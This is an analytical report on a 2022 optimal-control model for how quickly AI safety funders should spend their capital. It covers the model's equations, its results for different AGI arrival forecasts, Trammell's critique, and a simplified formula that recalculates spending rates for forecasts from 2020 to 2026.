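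Cook estimated that a given amount of spending bought 90% as much influence in 2017 as in 2015, and 60% as much in 2022, and would eventually buy only 2% as much. The post describes this last figure as influence becoming 50 times as expensive, which is true if the budget stays the same. But because returns diminish so steeply, a funder who wants the same gain in influence after *c* has halved must spend 2^5, or 32, times as much. On a logistic curve through Cook's figures, *c* is about 0.2 in 2030, a third of its 2022 value, so the same gain costs roughly 200 times as much as in 2022. A growing stock of influence offsets some of this, since α_I is positive.

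### From the two stocks to a chance of success

The model combines research and influence into a single number, preparedness:

*S* = (γ × *R*^ρ + (1 − γ) × *I*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight γ, which Cook set at 0.6, is the relative importance of research. The exponent ρ sets how well one stock can replace the other. At ρ = 1, preparedness is a weighted average of the two stocks, and a unit of research always adds the same amount. As ρ falls, a funder with plenty of research and little influence gains more from adding influence. When ρ is very negative, the scarcer stock alone determines preparedness.

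Cook chose ρ = 0.3, reasoning that AI safety is mainly a technical problem but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing AI developers. The formula doesn't quite express that belief. Whenever ρ is above zero, enough research can make preparedness as high as one likes even with no influence at all. Someone who thinks that some influence is indispensable should choose a value of zero or below. (At exactly zero the formula becomes *R*^γ × *I*^(1−γ), but the program needs a value slightly away from zero.)

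If AGI arrives when preparedness is *S*, the probability of success is

*Q* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*l* × (*S* − *S₀*)))

The Center on Long-Term Risk's page shows only the denominator of the formula for the chance of success, which is always above 1, so it cannot be a probability. The full formula gives an S-shaped curve that passes 50% at *S₀*, and *l* sets how steep it is. Each extra unit of preparedness raises the chance of success by more than the last until the chance reaches 50%, and by less after that.

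Users set *S₀* indirectly by giving the probability that AGI would go well if it arrived this year, and the program calculates where the present falls on the curve. Cook's general guess was 10%, with a steepness of 0.15, but the main results use three other settings. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Steepness *l* | Extra preparedness needed for a 50% chance |
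|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 units |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 units |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 units |

The curve also gets flatter as the problem gets harder, so the three cases differ more than you would expect from their starting probabilities alone. A funder in the hard case needs almost twelve times as much additional preparedness as one in the easy case.

These probabilities should cover only the cases where the funder's work can make a difference. Suppose someone thinks that, whatever anyone does, there is a 20% chance that AGI will go well and a 30% chance that it will go badly. The overall chance of success is then 20% plus half of *Q*, the chance of success in the remaining cases. The schedule that maximizes *Q* also maximizes that sum, so the funder can ignore the 20% and the 30%. Two people can therefore disagree widely about the overall risk from AI and still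 follow the same schedule.

### Adding up over arrival dates

The model averages the probability of success over all the possible arrival dates. The funder maximizes

*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × *e*^(−*dt*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the arrival distribution, a lognormal curve through two dates that the user supplies, and *d* is the discount rate. The integral adds up, for each moment, the chance that AGI arrives then multiplied by the chance that it goes well. At Cook's discount rate of 2% a year, success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as success in 2022.

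*U* is therefore somewhat lower than the plain probability of success. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* explains that its maximum is below 1 even if success is certain. For example, if AGI were sure to arrive in 2040, the maximum would be about 0.70.

### Doubling a year's research budget

With η_R = 0.3, a funder who doubles research spending produces 23% more new research (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). Doubling the output takes ten times the spending. For influence, doubling spending produces 15% more, and doubling the output takes 32 times the spending.

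The effect on the chance of success depends on the starting stocks. Cook estimated that funders had spent $198 million on research since 2005, with spending growing by 25% a year, and $167 million on influence since 2015, growing by 40% a year. Running the equations over those years, with money in millions of dollars, gives roughly 27 units of research and 7 of influence, which makes preparedness about 17. Influence has to start slightly above zero in this calculation, because a stock of exactly zero never grows when α_I is positive.

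Suppose the funder spends $100 million on research over the next year. This produces 100^0.3, or 3.98, units of new research, while about 0.8 units of old research decay, so the stock rises to 30.2. With $200 million, the new research comes to 4.90 units and the stock rises to 31.1. If influence stays at 7 units and the problem is of medium difficulty, the chance of success at the end of the year is

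- 9.7% if the funder spends nothing on research;
- 11.3% with $100 million;
- 11.7% with $200 million.

The first $100 million adds 1.6 percentage points, and the second adds only 0.4. If the funder saves the second $100 million instead, it grows to $120 million and can pay for another year's research. The funder loses by waiting only if AGI arrives before the money is spent.

The same figures show how strongly the exponent favors small budgets. Spending the entire $4 billion on research in one year would add only 12 units, less than half of what the field built up with $198 million over 17 years. It is plausible that nobody could spend $4 billion well in a year. It is less obvious that the money would buy less than half as much as about a twentieth of that sum bought over 17 years, and the recommended schedules depend on this assumption.

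### How the solver finds the schedule

The funder has to choose *x* and *y* for every moment until 2100, when the calculation ends. Cook and Corlouer use optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing a whole path over time. The method gives each stock a *shadow price*, also called a costate, which is the amount that one more unit of the stock at a given moment would add to *U*. With shadow prices *v_M*, *v_R* and *v_I*, the next step is to form the Hamiltonian:

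*H* = *Q* × *p* × *e*^(−*dt*) + *v_M* × (change in *M*) + *v_R* × (change in *R*) + *v_I* × (change in *I*)

The first term is what the present moment contributes to *U*. The others give the value of what the funder is adding to each stock or using up. The best schedule has to meet three sets of conditions:

- ∂*H*/∂*x* = 0 and ∂*H*/∂*y* = 0 at every moment;
- d*v_M*/d*t* = −∂*H*/∂*M*, and likewise for *v_R* with *R* and *v_I* with *I*;
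- *M* = 0, *v_R* = 0 and *v_I* = 0 at the end.

The second line is the standard form, as in the University of Oslo's *Essentials of optimal control theory in ECON 4140* (2019). The post leaves out the minus signs. Without them, the value of a dollar would rise over time at the rate of interest. It should fall, because a dollar held earlier has longer to grow.

The first line means that the last dollar spent on research is worth exactly as much as a dollar saved. With Cook's α_R of zero, it gives

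*x* = (η_R × *v_R* / *v_M*)^(1 / (1 − η_R))

If the value of research doubles relative to the value of money, the funder spends about 2.7 times as much on it.

The arrival distribution enters the model through *v_R*, the shadow price of research. This price is the sum of the extra chance of success that a unit of research would bring in each later year, weighted by the probability that AGI arrives that year and reduced for decay and discounting. The resulting rule is much like the 4.8% threshold for the donor with $100 million. If there is no fire alarm, yearly research spending in dollars rises as long as the growth rate of money plus the decay rate of research exceeds the share of research's remaining value that comes from AGI arriving this year. Spending starts to fall once that share passes 23% if money grows at 20%, or 11.5% if it grows at 8.5%.

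The funder knows the 2022 stocks but not the 2022 shadow prices, which depend on the whole future and are determined by conditions that apply in 2100. A computer therefore cannot solve the model just by stepping forward from 2022. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that such problems require adjusting the unknown values until the conditions at both ends are all satisfied.

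Cook and Corlouer use a solver from SciPy, a free scientific software library. The user gives it a grid of dates and a rough guess for all six curves, three for the stocks and three for the shadow prices. The solver connects the dates with cubic curves and adjusts them together until they satisfy the equations and the six end conditions. It then measures the remaining error in each interval. By default, it stops when the relative error is below 0.1% in every interval, and fails if it would need more than 1,000 dates.

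A schedule that meets all the conditions may not be the best one. Texas A&M University's *A quick introduction to Optimal Control* (2023) states that the conditions guarantee a solution, which is true when returns diminish throughout. In this model, returns increase on the lower half of the S-curve, so one schedule may meet the conditions by spending heavily to reach the steep part while another meets them by spending slowly. SciPy's documentation includes a problem with two solutions, and the solver's starting guess determines which one it finds. Cook and Corlouer ran further optimization to avoid settling on an inferior schedule, but acknowledge that the program does not always find the best one.

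A reader who wants to rebuild the model can begin with a version that Cook and Corlouer also solved. It has only money and research, with no decay, discount or influence, and constant growth of 10%:

yearly change in *M* = 0.10 × *M* − *x*

yearly change in *R* = *x*^0.3

The starting capital is still $4 billion, and the chance of success follows an S-curve that depends only on *R*. This version needs only a few inputs, and the other features can be added back one at a time.

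### The fire alarm

The model has an optional fire alarm, when the funder learns that AGI is exactly *T* years away and can spend a fraction *f* of the remaining money before AGI arrives. Cook set *T* at half a year, with a 90% range from one month to two years. This is a guess at how far a less cautious company would be behind a leading one that had built AGI but was holding it back for safety reasons. Cook set *f* at only 10%, with a range from 1% to 50%, because the funder might suspect a false alarm or be unable to sell investments or make grants quickly enough.

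During the alarm, the funder spends at a constant rate and the stocks don't decay. These simplifications give a formula for the research stock when AGI arrives. If the funder spends *z* a year on research during the alarm,

*R̂* = (*R*^(1−α) + (1 − α) × *z*^η × *T*)^(1 / (1−α))

where α and η take separate values for the alarm period. Influence follows the same formula, with *z*^η multiplied by the competition factor. The program then uses these final stocks in place of *R* and *I* when it calculates preparedness. In this version *p*(*t*) has to be the distribution of the date of the alarm, which comes *T* years before AGI.

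Cook expected money spent at the last minute to achieve little. People might panic, the most useful work might be possible only inside a secure laboratory, and researchers who think AGI is near might care less about pay. But everyone would know what AGI looks like, and a funder could carry out a plan prepared in advance. Cook set the returns exponents at 0.05 for research and 0.1 for influence, and α at 0.3 for both.

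With an exponent of 0.05, the amount of money spent hardly affects the stock. If a funder has $4 billion left, can spend $400 million and puts half of that into research, the stock rises from 27 to about 28.8 units. With $40 million left, it rises to about 28.5. Saving more money for the alarm therefore helps little, as long as the funder has some left.

The main results leave out the fire alarm by setting *f* to zero, which avoids an error Trammell found in how this part of the model treats units of money. Cook later called the implementation "subtly problematic" and had not recomputed the results with a corrected version.

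### The alternate model

Cook and Corlouer also built a model in which the funder decides when to use up a stock of capacity. Capacity *K* includes skills, people, trust and general knowledge as well as money, and it grows if left alone. Using it, which they call *crunching*, produces direct work *C* that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. Examples are putting a safety method into a current AI system, or asking a policymaker for a favor. If the funder uses capacity at the rate *x*,

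yearly change in *K* = *r*(*t*) × *K* − *x*

yearly change in *C* = *x*^η × *c*(*t*) − λ_C × *C*

The chance of success follows an S-curve in *C*, and the objective is the same as before. The equations have the same form as those for money and influence, with different numbers. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%, so unused capacity grows about 17-fold over ten years. Direct work decays at a rate of 0.5 a year, which leaves 61% of it after one year and 37% after two. The returns exponent is 0.3, as for research, and the competition factor never falls below 0.5, because much direct work doesn't compete with anyone else's.

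These numbers make waiting much more attractive than in the main model. Research bought in 2022 would still have over half its value 20 years later, so a funder can build it up well before AGI. Direct work done in 2022 would be almost worthless within a decade, so the funder has to fund it close to when AGI arrives.

The S-curve also needs a different input, the user's estimate of the chance of success if the funder used half of its capacity for one year and AGI then arrived. Cook guessed 25%, which is the medium case, and the easy and hard cases use 50% and 10%. This chance is hard to estimate because capacity combines trust with money, and the resulting schedule gives a share of capacity to use rather than a budget in dollars. Cook and Corlouer therefore relied mainly on the research-and-influence model. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* suggests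 that the alternate model is more useful for individuals and teams, who must decide when to stop training and recruiting and start on the work itself.

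## Spending rates the 2022 model gives for medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050

Cook and Corlouer ran the research-and-influence model nine times, once for each combination of three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. They kept all other inputs at Cook's estimates, including starting capital of $4 billion and no fire alarm. The Center on Long-Term Risk published the full schedules as graphs and described their averages in words. The table shows the average share of remaining capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

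| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer give inconsistent rates for the hard problem. For a 2050 median, they give about 5% in one passage and 6.5% in another. A third passage gives 6% for 2040 and 9% for 2050, which would mean spending faster when AGI is further away. They probably swapped those two numbers, since 9% for 2040 and 6% for 2050 would roughly match the other figures. The rates in the bottom row are therefore reliable only to within a few percentage points.

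In the first year, a funder with $4 billion would spend $1.4 billion at a 35% rate, $480 million at 12% and $200 million at 5%. On Cook's inputs, unspent money grows by about 14% a year on average between 2022 and 2030, so a fund that spends less than that still grows. At a constant 35%, the fund would shrink to about $0.8 billion by 2030. At 12% it would grow to $4.8 billion, and at 5% to $8.4 billion.

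In every case, research and influence each get roughly half the money at first. Spending on influence drops faster after 2030, probably because competition makes influence much more expensive.

### Why a harder problem can speed up spending or slow it down

A harder problem raises the best spending rate from 25% to 35% with a 2030 median, but lowers it by about ten percentage points with a 2040 or 2050 median. Cook and Corlouer note this reversal but don't explain it. The S-shaped success curve, which is steepest at a 50% chance of success, may be the reason.

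In the easy case, the funder starts only 5.5 units short of the 50% point. A funder who spends 25% a year, split evenly between research and influence, reaches that point during the second year. After that, each unit adds less, so it makes sense to spread out the spending and keep some money in case AGI arrives late.

In the hard case, the 50% point is 64 units away, and the funder can't afford to reach it by 2030. At this stage each unit still adds more than the last, so the funder benefits from concentrating preparedness in the years when AGI is most likely. The funder therefore has to spend quickly if the median is 2030, but does better to let the money grow first if it is 2050.

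Even aggressive spending achieves little against the hard problem. According to the model's equations, spending a constant 35% a year raises the chance of success from 4% in 2022 to about 8% in 2030, while spending 4% a year raises it to about 6%. Spending 25% a year also raises it to about 8% by 2030, slightly more slowly but with twice as much money left over. Returns diminish so steeply in the model that different rates can produce similar results, so the gap between 25% and 35% isn't very meaningful for a donor.

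### Which published forecast each median resembles

Cook and Corlouer chose round numbers for the medians. The only forecast they quote alongside their timeline inputs is the Metaculus forecast of October 2022, which had quartiles of 2030, 2040 and 2072. Their 2040 curve gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2060, which implies a 25% chance by about 2030. The curve matches the first two Metaculus quartiles, but its third quartile is twelve years earlier.

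Cotra's 2022 update also had a median of 2040, but it was for transformative AI and gave a lower chance by 2030 (15%, compared with 23% on the model's 2040 curve). A curve fitted to her percentiles would probably lead to somewhat slower spending this decade.

The 2050 curve is close to the forecast in the 2020 biological-anchors report. The curve puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 9%, and the report put the chance of transformative AI by then at 8%. The curve is a little too early to match the report for 2036, at 23% against 15%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median for machines that can do all tasks was similar, at 2047, but the chance reached 10% much earlier, by 2027.

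In 2022, a 2030 median was earlier than the main forecast of any of these three kinds. The Metaculus median is now November 2030, but a donor who starts in December 2026 has four years to prepare, whereas the model's funder had eight. The model's 2030 case now most closely corresponds to a median of late 2034, so a donor who accepts the current Metaculus date can't use the table's 25–35% as the answer.

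The 2030 and 2040 curves also differ in width. Both put the chance of AGI arriving within the first two years at about 2%. The difference in spending comes from the funder's expectations for later years. By 2027, the chance is 25% on the 2030 curve and 12% on the 2040 curve.

### What funders were spending, and what they stood to gain

Every rate in the table is higher than what funders were spending at the time, which Cook and Corlouer put at no more than about 3% a year. They based this on two large funders. Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021 and had about $17.8 billion. If it meant to spend a sixth of that on AI risk, its rate was just under 3%. The FTX Future Fund had granted about $31 million in a little over a year. If it had set aside a tenth of $16.6 billion for AI, its rate was 1.9%. They put the rate at around 3% for funders concerned with *s-risks*, which are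 risks of suffering on an enormous scale.

These percentages depend on how much money counts as reserved for AI safety. The two funders' grants together are 2.8% of the model's $4 billion, which agrees with the estimate. Without Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, the starting capital is about $2.3 billion, and Open Philanthropy's $80 million alone is 3.5% of that.

To measure the effect of spending too slowly, Cook and Corlouer compared each best schedule with a constant schedule of 2% a year on research and 2% on influence. This 4% total is a little more than funders were spending, though they might have been planning to spend more later. The table shows how much higher the discounted chance of success is under the best schedule.

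| Median arrival date | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37.6% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| 2040 | 18.4% | 14.9% | 5.85% |
| 2050 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 1.55% |

These gains are relative, so a gain of 39.3% would turn a 20% chance of success into about 28%. Cook and Corlouer call them lower bounds because the solver may have missed a better schedule and because they counted successes after 2100 for the 4% funder but not for the best schedule.

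The gains are largest where AGI is close and the problem is manageable. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the best rate is only slightly above 4% a year, so a funder loses almost nothing by spending 4%. Researchers who think the problem is very hard and AGI is distant can accept the model and still see no urgent reason to change the budget.

Some of the post's summary claims don't match this table. Cook and Corlouer write that the best schedule is around 30% better than spending 4% a year in the case with medium difficulty and a 2040 median, but the table has 14.9%. They also compare the best schedule with a "default" in which the funder spends exactly what the money earns, and find a gain of 5–15% in most cases. The largest gain, 15%, is for the hard problem with a 2030 median. This is difficult to reconcile with a gain of only 12.3% over the 4% funder in the same case, because the default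 funder spends about 14% a year on average until 2030, which is much closer to the best rate of 35%, and so should lose less.

One reader of the post wondered whether spending so much more would help, since funders may already support every project they think is worthwhile, and paying for weaker ones could do harm or give the field a reputation for waste. The model can't represent this possibility because it assumes extra spending always adds at least a little to research or influence. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that funders seemed short of people to vet grants and of good projects that could use more money. They expected this to ease as funders started new projects, but the model keeps the returns exponents constant over time.

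### The alternate model's rates

Cook and Corlouer write that their alternate model, in which a funder uses up a stock of skills, trust and money, also supports higher spending. The support is weak, because with medians of 2040 and 2050 the best plan uses no more than about 3% of capacity a year in the near term. The rate rises to between 5% and 10% only with a 2030 median.

These rates measure the share of capacity a movement uses on immediate work, so they are not comparable with the share of money it spends. Training a researcher costs money but builds capacity, so it doesn't count towards these rates. A movement could spend 15% of its money every year and still use very little of its capacity on immediate work.

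In all nine runs of the alternate model, the heaviest use comes after the single most likely year of AGI's arrival. That year is only about 2024, 2027 or 2033, depending on the curve, which is long before the medians. A funder who expects AGI around 2040 has little reason to use up everything by 2027, especially if capacity grows by 20–40% a year. The result is therefore less strange than it sounds, though one reader found it so counterintuitive that it might count against the model.

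### One plan for uncertain inputs

Each of the nine cases assumes that the funder knows everything except when AGI will arrive. In November 2022, Cook dropped this assumption and ran a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges of plausible values. Cook wanted to find a simple plan that does well across many possible worlds.

If the funder must spend the same share of capital every year, the best share is 4–6%, a range that includes the 4% used as the poor alternative in the main results. If the funder can change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan is to spend about 8% a year until then and 6% afterward. Cook still concluded that funders were spending too little, but a rise from 3% to 8% is much smaller than a rise to 30%.

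Part of the reason is that a fixed rate has to work for the whole century. At 30% a year, the funder would have about 4% of the starting capital left by 2040 and could do almost nothing if AGI came later. But this can't be the main reason, because allowing a separate rate for the years before 2030 raises the rate for those years only to 8%.

Uncertainty about the other inputs probably matters more. Spending is high in several of the nine cases because the funder knows that AGI is close or that the problem is easy. A funder who doesn't know this has to keep money for worlds where AGI is late, and can't spend at 35% just because that rate would be right in one case. Investments can also lose money in the simulation, whereas they always grow in the main model.

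The simulation also includes a fire alarm, which the main results leave out. Cook thought removing it would probably raise the recommended rates, but in the main model, adding an alarm raised spending before the alarm. The difference may come from the returns on spending during the alarm. In the main model, these returns are so low that the amount saved for the alarm hardly matters. In the simulation, they are the same as before the alarm, so saving for it is worthwhile.

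Cook drew few samples and called the results preliminary, so the exact rates could change with more computing time. The simulation also splits spending equally between research and influence and leaves past spending fixed. A version with four periods instead of two came with a warning not to take it too seriously. Most donors don't know how hard AI safety is, and for them the simulation is still a better guide than any of the nine cases.

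In the same series of posts, Cook named AI timelines as the main reason for favoring faster spending. If AGI were less likely than not to arrive this century, Cook would "almost certainly" want donors to spend less than they were.

### Growth, discount rate and starting capital

Cook and Corlouer also changed one input at a time. They tried discount rates of 0.5%, 2% and 5% a year and found that a higher rate leads to more spending now.

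The 2022 model's main assumption is that the growth of capital falls from 20% a year towards 8.5%. Two slower growth paths were also tested, a constant 5% and a rate that falls from 10% to 5% within five years. Slower growth lowered the best spending rate, though it stayed above what funders were spending and above the growth rate itself. In the simple Ramsey formula, slower growth raises the best rate, because waiting earns less. The S-curve probably explains the difference. A funder whose money grows slowly is poorer over the whole plan, and in this model poorer funders spend a smaller share of their money.

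Cook and Corlouer found this effect of wealth by varying the starting capital. With $40 billion, the funder spends at a much higher rate and tries to reach the steep part of the success curve immediately, while a funder with $400 million saves to reach it later. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the discounted chance of success for a range of budgets.

| Starting capital | Discounted chance of success |
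|---|---|
| $4 million | 3% |
| $40 million | 4.4% |
| $400 million | 9.2% |
| $2 billion | 21.9% |
| $4 billion | 31.7% |
| $6 billion | 38.6% |
| $40 billion | 66.8% |

Even with almost no money, the chance is 3%, because the field already has some research and influence. Throughout the table, each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The returns exponents are low enough to outweigh the increasing returns that the S-curve alone would give a small fund.

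The collapse of FTX therefore lowered the recommended rates in two ways. It left $2.3 billion, for which the table implies a roughly 24% chance of success, a quarter less than with $4 billion. Growth without Bankman-Fried's fortune had also been much slower. A funder who reran the nine cases with these inputs would get lower rates than the published ones, though Cook and Corlouer's tests suggest they would still be above 3%.

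Spending also increases if both returns exponents are raised by half, because large annual budgets are then less wasteful. It rises whether existing research makes new research cheaper or more expensive. The second result is surprising, and Cook and Corlouer left it for later work. If influence is indispensable, the funder has to buy it quickly because it is scarce and getting more expensive, but if research can fully replace it, nearly all the money goes to research.

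Some combinations of inputs can outweigh the timeline. In one run with a 2030 median, the funder saves in the early years, in effect betting that AGI will arrive late. This run assumes that success would have only a 0.1% chance at present, that research can largely replace influence, and that the discount rate is 0.5%. In another run, with a 2050 median and medium difficulty, the funder spends quickly because research is a poor substitute for influence, which will soon become too expensive. Cook and Corlouer thought this second possibility deserved more study, since the chance to buy influence cheaply would not last.

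### Trammell's critique

Philip Trammell, who recommends much slower spending in his work on patient philanthropy, sent Cook several pages of comments. He had only skimmed parts of the post. He thought the general approach was largely right for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget, but that the model had errors large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable.

His broader concern was that the model assumes a single funder. A donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how other donors and AI companies will respond, which turns the problem into a game. Trammell's own models are simple games, which he gave as part of the reason his conclusions differ. But games quickly become impossible to solve as a modeller adds realistic detail. He didn't know whether assuming a single funder or using a simple game was closer to the truth for AI safety.

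The published rates are advice for the field as a whole, so a single donor can't just copy them. The difference between the field's best rate and the donor's own is large for a donor other than Open Philanthropy. Suppose the best rate for the whole field is 12% and a donor holds a tenth of the money, while everyone else spends 3%. To bring the total up to 12%, this donor would have to spend 93% of the fund in one year. Even that would fail if the others responded by cutting their own budgets.

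Cook accepted the point as fair. The project had started with s-risks, where there is essentially one large funder. Cook thought the assumption still worked well enough for AI risk in general, because the funders share a goal and their work probably doesn't lead AI companies to put less effort into safety.

Trammell also found an error in the fire alarm. Cook gave research spending an exponent of 0.3 in normal times and 0.05 during the alarm, intending to make last-minute money less effective. But which exponent gives the higher output depends on the unit of money. The table shows the output of spending $200 million a year on research, before any effect of the existing stock.

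| Unit of money | Normal times (exponent 0.3) | During the alarm (exponent 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 309 | 2.6 |
| Millions of dollars | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Billions of dollars | 0.62 | 0.92 |

The rows differ only in the unit used to measure spending. In dollars, ordinary spending is more than a hundred times as productive as spending during the alarm. In millions of dollars, it is less than four times as productive, and in billions, spending during the alarm is more productive.

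Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so the error doesn't affect them, which is a good defense of the nine cases. Cook added that the model counts money in millions and starts with thousands of units, so it should avoid the reversal in the bottom row. It does at these budgets, but the size of the penalty for waiting is still arbitrary.

The defense doesn't cover the separate fire-alarm results. Cook and Corlouer found that being able to spend 10% of the remaining money during a six-month alarm raises the discounted chance of success by 36%, and that being able to spend 20% during a year-long alarm raises it by 56%. Both figures, and the finding that an alarm increases spending beforehand, depend on the faulty comparison. The November simulation is less exposed to the error because it uses the same returns before and during the alarm. Cook also conceded that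 if there will be many good uses for money after an alarm, the spending rates in the main results are probably too high.

Cook planned to fix the error by using the same exponent throughout and multiplying the output by a constant during the alarm. The follow-up would also have accounted for the smaller amount of money available and the earlier Metaculus dates, two changes that push the spending rate in opposite directions. No corrected version seems to have appeared.

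## One formula applied to all three kinds of forecast

No published study runs one spending model on the biological-anchors report, Metaculus and the researcher surveys together. Comparing rates from different studies mixes the effect of the forecast with the effect of the model. The rates below were calculated for this report by applying the same simple model to each forecast's published percentiles.

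The simple model is a reduced version of the model the Center on Long-Term Risk published in 2022. It includes money and research but leaves out influence, decay and the fire alarm, and at first it has no discount rate. Cook and Corlouer solved a version almost this simple, but they kept the S-shaped curve for the chance of success, so they needed a numerical solver. If the chance of success rises linearly with research, the best first-year rate is given by one formula that a reader can check in a spreadsheet.

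### Deriving the formula

The funder starts with money *M₀*, earns a return *r*, and spends *x*(*s*) in year *s*. Research accumulates as

yearly change in *R* = *x*(*s*)^η

If AGI arrives in year *t*, the research that counts is everything bought before *t*. With *p*(*t*) as the arrival distribution, the funder maximizes

*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) × [∫₀^*t* *x*(*s*)^η d*s*] d*t*

The inner integral adds up research for one arrival date, and the outer one averages over arrival dates. The order can be swapped. Research bought in year *s* helps in every case where AGI arrives after *s*, and the total probability of those cases is the survival probability *S*(*s*). So

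*U* = ∫ *x*(*s*)^η × *S*(*s*) d*s*

Each year's research output is weighted by the chance that AGI has not yet arrived. Existing research adds a constant to *U*, and the slope of the straight line multiplies *U* by a constant, so neither affects the schedule.

A dollar kept until year *s* grows to e^(*rs*) dollars. On the best schedule, the last dollar must do equally well whichever year the funder saves it for, which means that *x*(*s*)^(η−1) × *S*(*s*) × e^(*rs*) has the same value in every year. Rearranging gives

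*x*(*s*) = *x*(0) × [*S*(*s*) × e^(*rs*)]^(1/(1−η))

The funder also has to spend exactly what it has, so the spending in all years, discounted at the rate *r*, must add up to *M₀*. Substituting the schedule into that condition gives the spending rate at the start:

first-year rate = 1 / ∫ *S*(*s*)^(1/(1−η)) × e^(*rηs*/(1−η)) d*s*

The formula no longer depends on how much money a funder has. A funder with $40 billion and one with $400 million should spend the same share of their money, whereas in the full 2022 model the richer one spends faster.

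Assuming a constant hazard *h* provides a check on the formula. The survival probability is then e^(−*hs*), and with no end date the formula reduces to (*h* − *ηr*) / (1 − η). This is the Ramsey rule from the patient-philanthropy literature with the AGI hazard in place of the discount rate. For *h* = 10%, *r* = 5% and η = 0.3, the spending rate is 12.1%. Cook's 90% range for η is 0.1 to 0.6, and the spending rate rises from 10.6% to 17.5% across it. At a hazard of 2%, the rate falls from 1.7% to zero over the same range, so a higher η widens the gap between the spending rates implied by early and late forecasts.

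With a real forecast, *S*(*s*) comes from a fitted lognormal curve, and we have to sum the integral year by year. The calculations below use η = 0.3 and *r* = 5%, and assume the funder spends everything by 2100. For the Metaculus forecast of October 2022, the expression inside the integral starts at 1 and falls to 0.79 in 2030, 0.55 in 2040 and 0.23 in 2100. The area under it is 33.3, and 1/33.3 is 3.0%.

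The curve's height in any year is proportional to the share of today's capital that the funder sets aside for that year. If AGI has not arrived by some later year, the best spending rate in that year is the curve's height at that point divided by the area under the curve from that year on.

### The rates for 2020, 2022 and 2026

The survey row for 2022 uses AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2059. AI Impacts later recalculated the date as 2060, a difference too small to matter here. The 10% date, 2029, comes from the restatement in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 10% and 50% dates give a spread σ of 1.3.

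The Metaculus row for late 2026 uses a median four years away and a σ of 1.5. No single pair of dates is clearly right for this forecast, and its quartiles imply a σ between 1.34 and 1.56. The last row uses the 2050 median from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and the σ of 1.3 from the 2022 survey, so that the two expert rows differ only in the median wait and the years left until 2100. The right-hand column adds a discount rate of 2% a year, as in the 2022 model.

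| Start | Forecast | Fitted to | First-year rate | With a 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Biological-anchors report | 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| 2022 | Cotra's update | 15% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| 2022 | Metaculus | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| 2022 | AI Impacts, all tasks | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2059 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| 2026 | Metaculus | 50% by late 2030, σ = 1.5 | 13% | 18% |
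| 2026 | Expert panel | 50% by 2050, σ = 1.3 | 2.2% | 4.7% |

In 2022, a funder who trusted Metaculus would have spent twice as fast as one who trusted the researcher survey. By late 2026, the ratio is more than five. With $100 million, the first funder would now spend about $13 million in the first year and the second about $2 million. Adding the discount rate lowers the ratio to 1.6 in 2022 and almost four in late 2026.

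The rate is roughly inversely proportional to the wait. Metaculus users' median wait fell from 18 years to four, while the experts' median fell from 37 years to 24, though the two groups of experts were different people. AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which also had a median wait of 24 years, gives a rate of 2.1%. The three sources also forecast different events, and the formula treats each event as the moment when research stops helping. These differences in definition therefore explain part of the fivefold gap, but it is hard to see how they could explain all of it, since the Metaculus question requires a robot and the expert panel's does not.

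The Metaculus rate rose to 13% almost entirely because users changed their minds. If they had learned nothing between 2022 and 2026 except that AGI had not arrived, the rate on the old curve would have risen only from 3.0% to 3.2%. The forecast can also change substantially within a year. The dates 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2026, 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, give a rate of about 8.5%, so a donor who reviewed the budget in February and again in October would have raised it by half.

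The formula does not work for the other Metaculus question, on the first weakly general system. Its 25% date had already passed by late October, and a lognormal distribution allows only positive waiting times.

The table has no 2026 row for biological anchors because nobody has published a full set of percentiles from the model with corrected inputs. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a corrected date of about 2030 for the successor model, close to the Metaculus median. That date would give the same 13% with the Metaculus spread, but 24% with a σ of 0.7, the value used for the 2022 model's shortest timelines. A funder who kept the 2020 curve and only removed the years that have passed would now spend 2.3%.

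### Two forecasts with the same median

Cotra's update and the October 2022 Metaculus forecast both have a median of 2040. The formula gives a higher rate for Cotra's forecast (3.9%) than for Metaculus's (3.0%), even though Cotra gave AI a lower chance of arriving by 2030 (15% compared with 25%), which seems like a reason to spend more slowly.

The reason is easiest to see when η is close to zero, because the formula then becomes 1 divided by the area under the survival curve, which is the average wait for AGI (counting any wait beyond 2100 as ending there). A wide curve puts more probability on early dates, but its longer tail has more effect on the average. Without the cap at 2100, the average wait is 24 years on the curve fitted to Cotra's dates and 37 years on the Metaculus curve. A funder using the wide curve holds back more money because it has a fair chance of still needing it in the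 2070s.

The same thing happens within a single forecast. Fitting the 2022 Metaculus curve to its 50% and 75% dates, instead of its two earlier dates, makes very early arrival more likely but lowers the spending rate to 2.6%.

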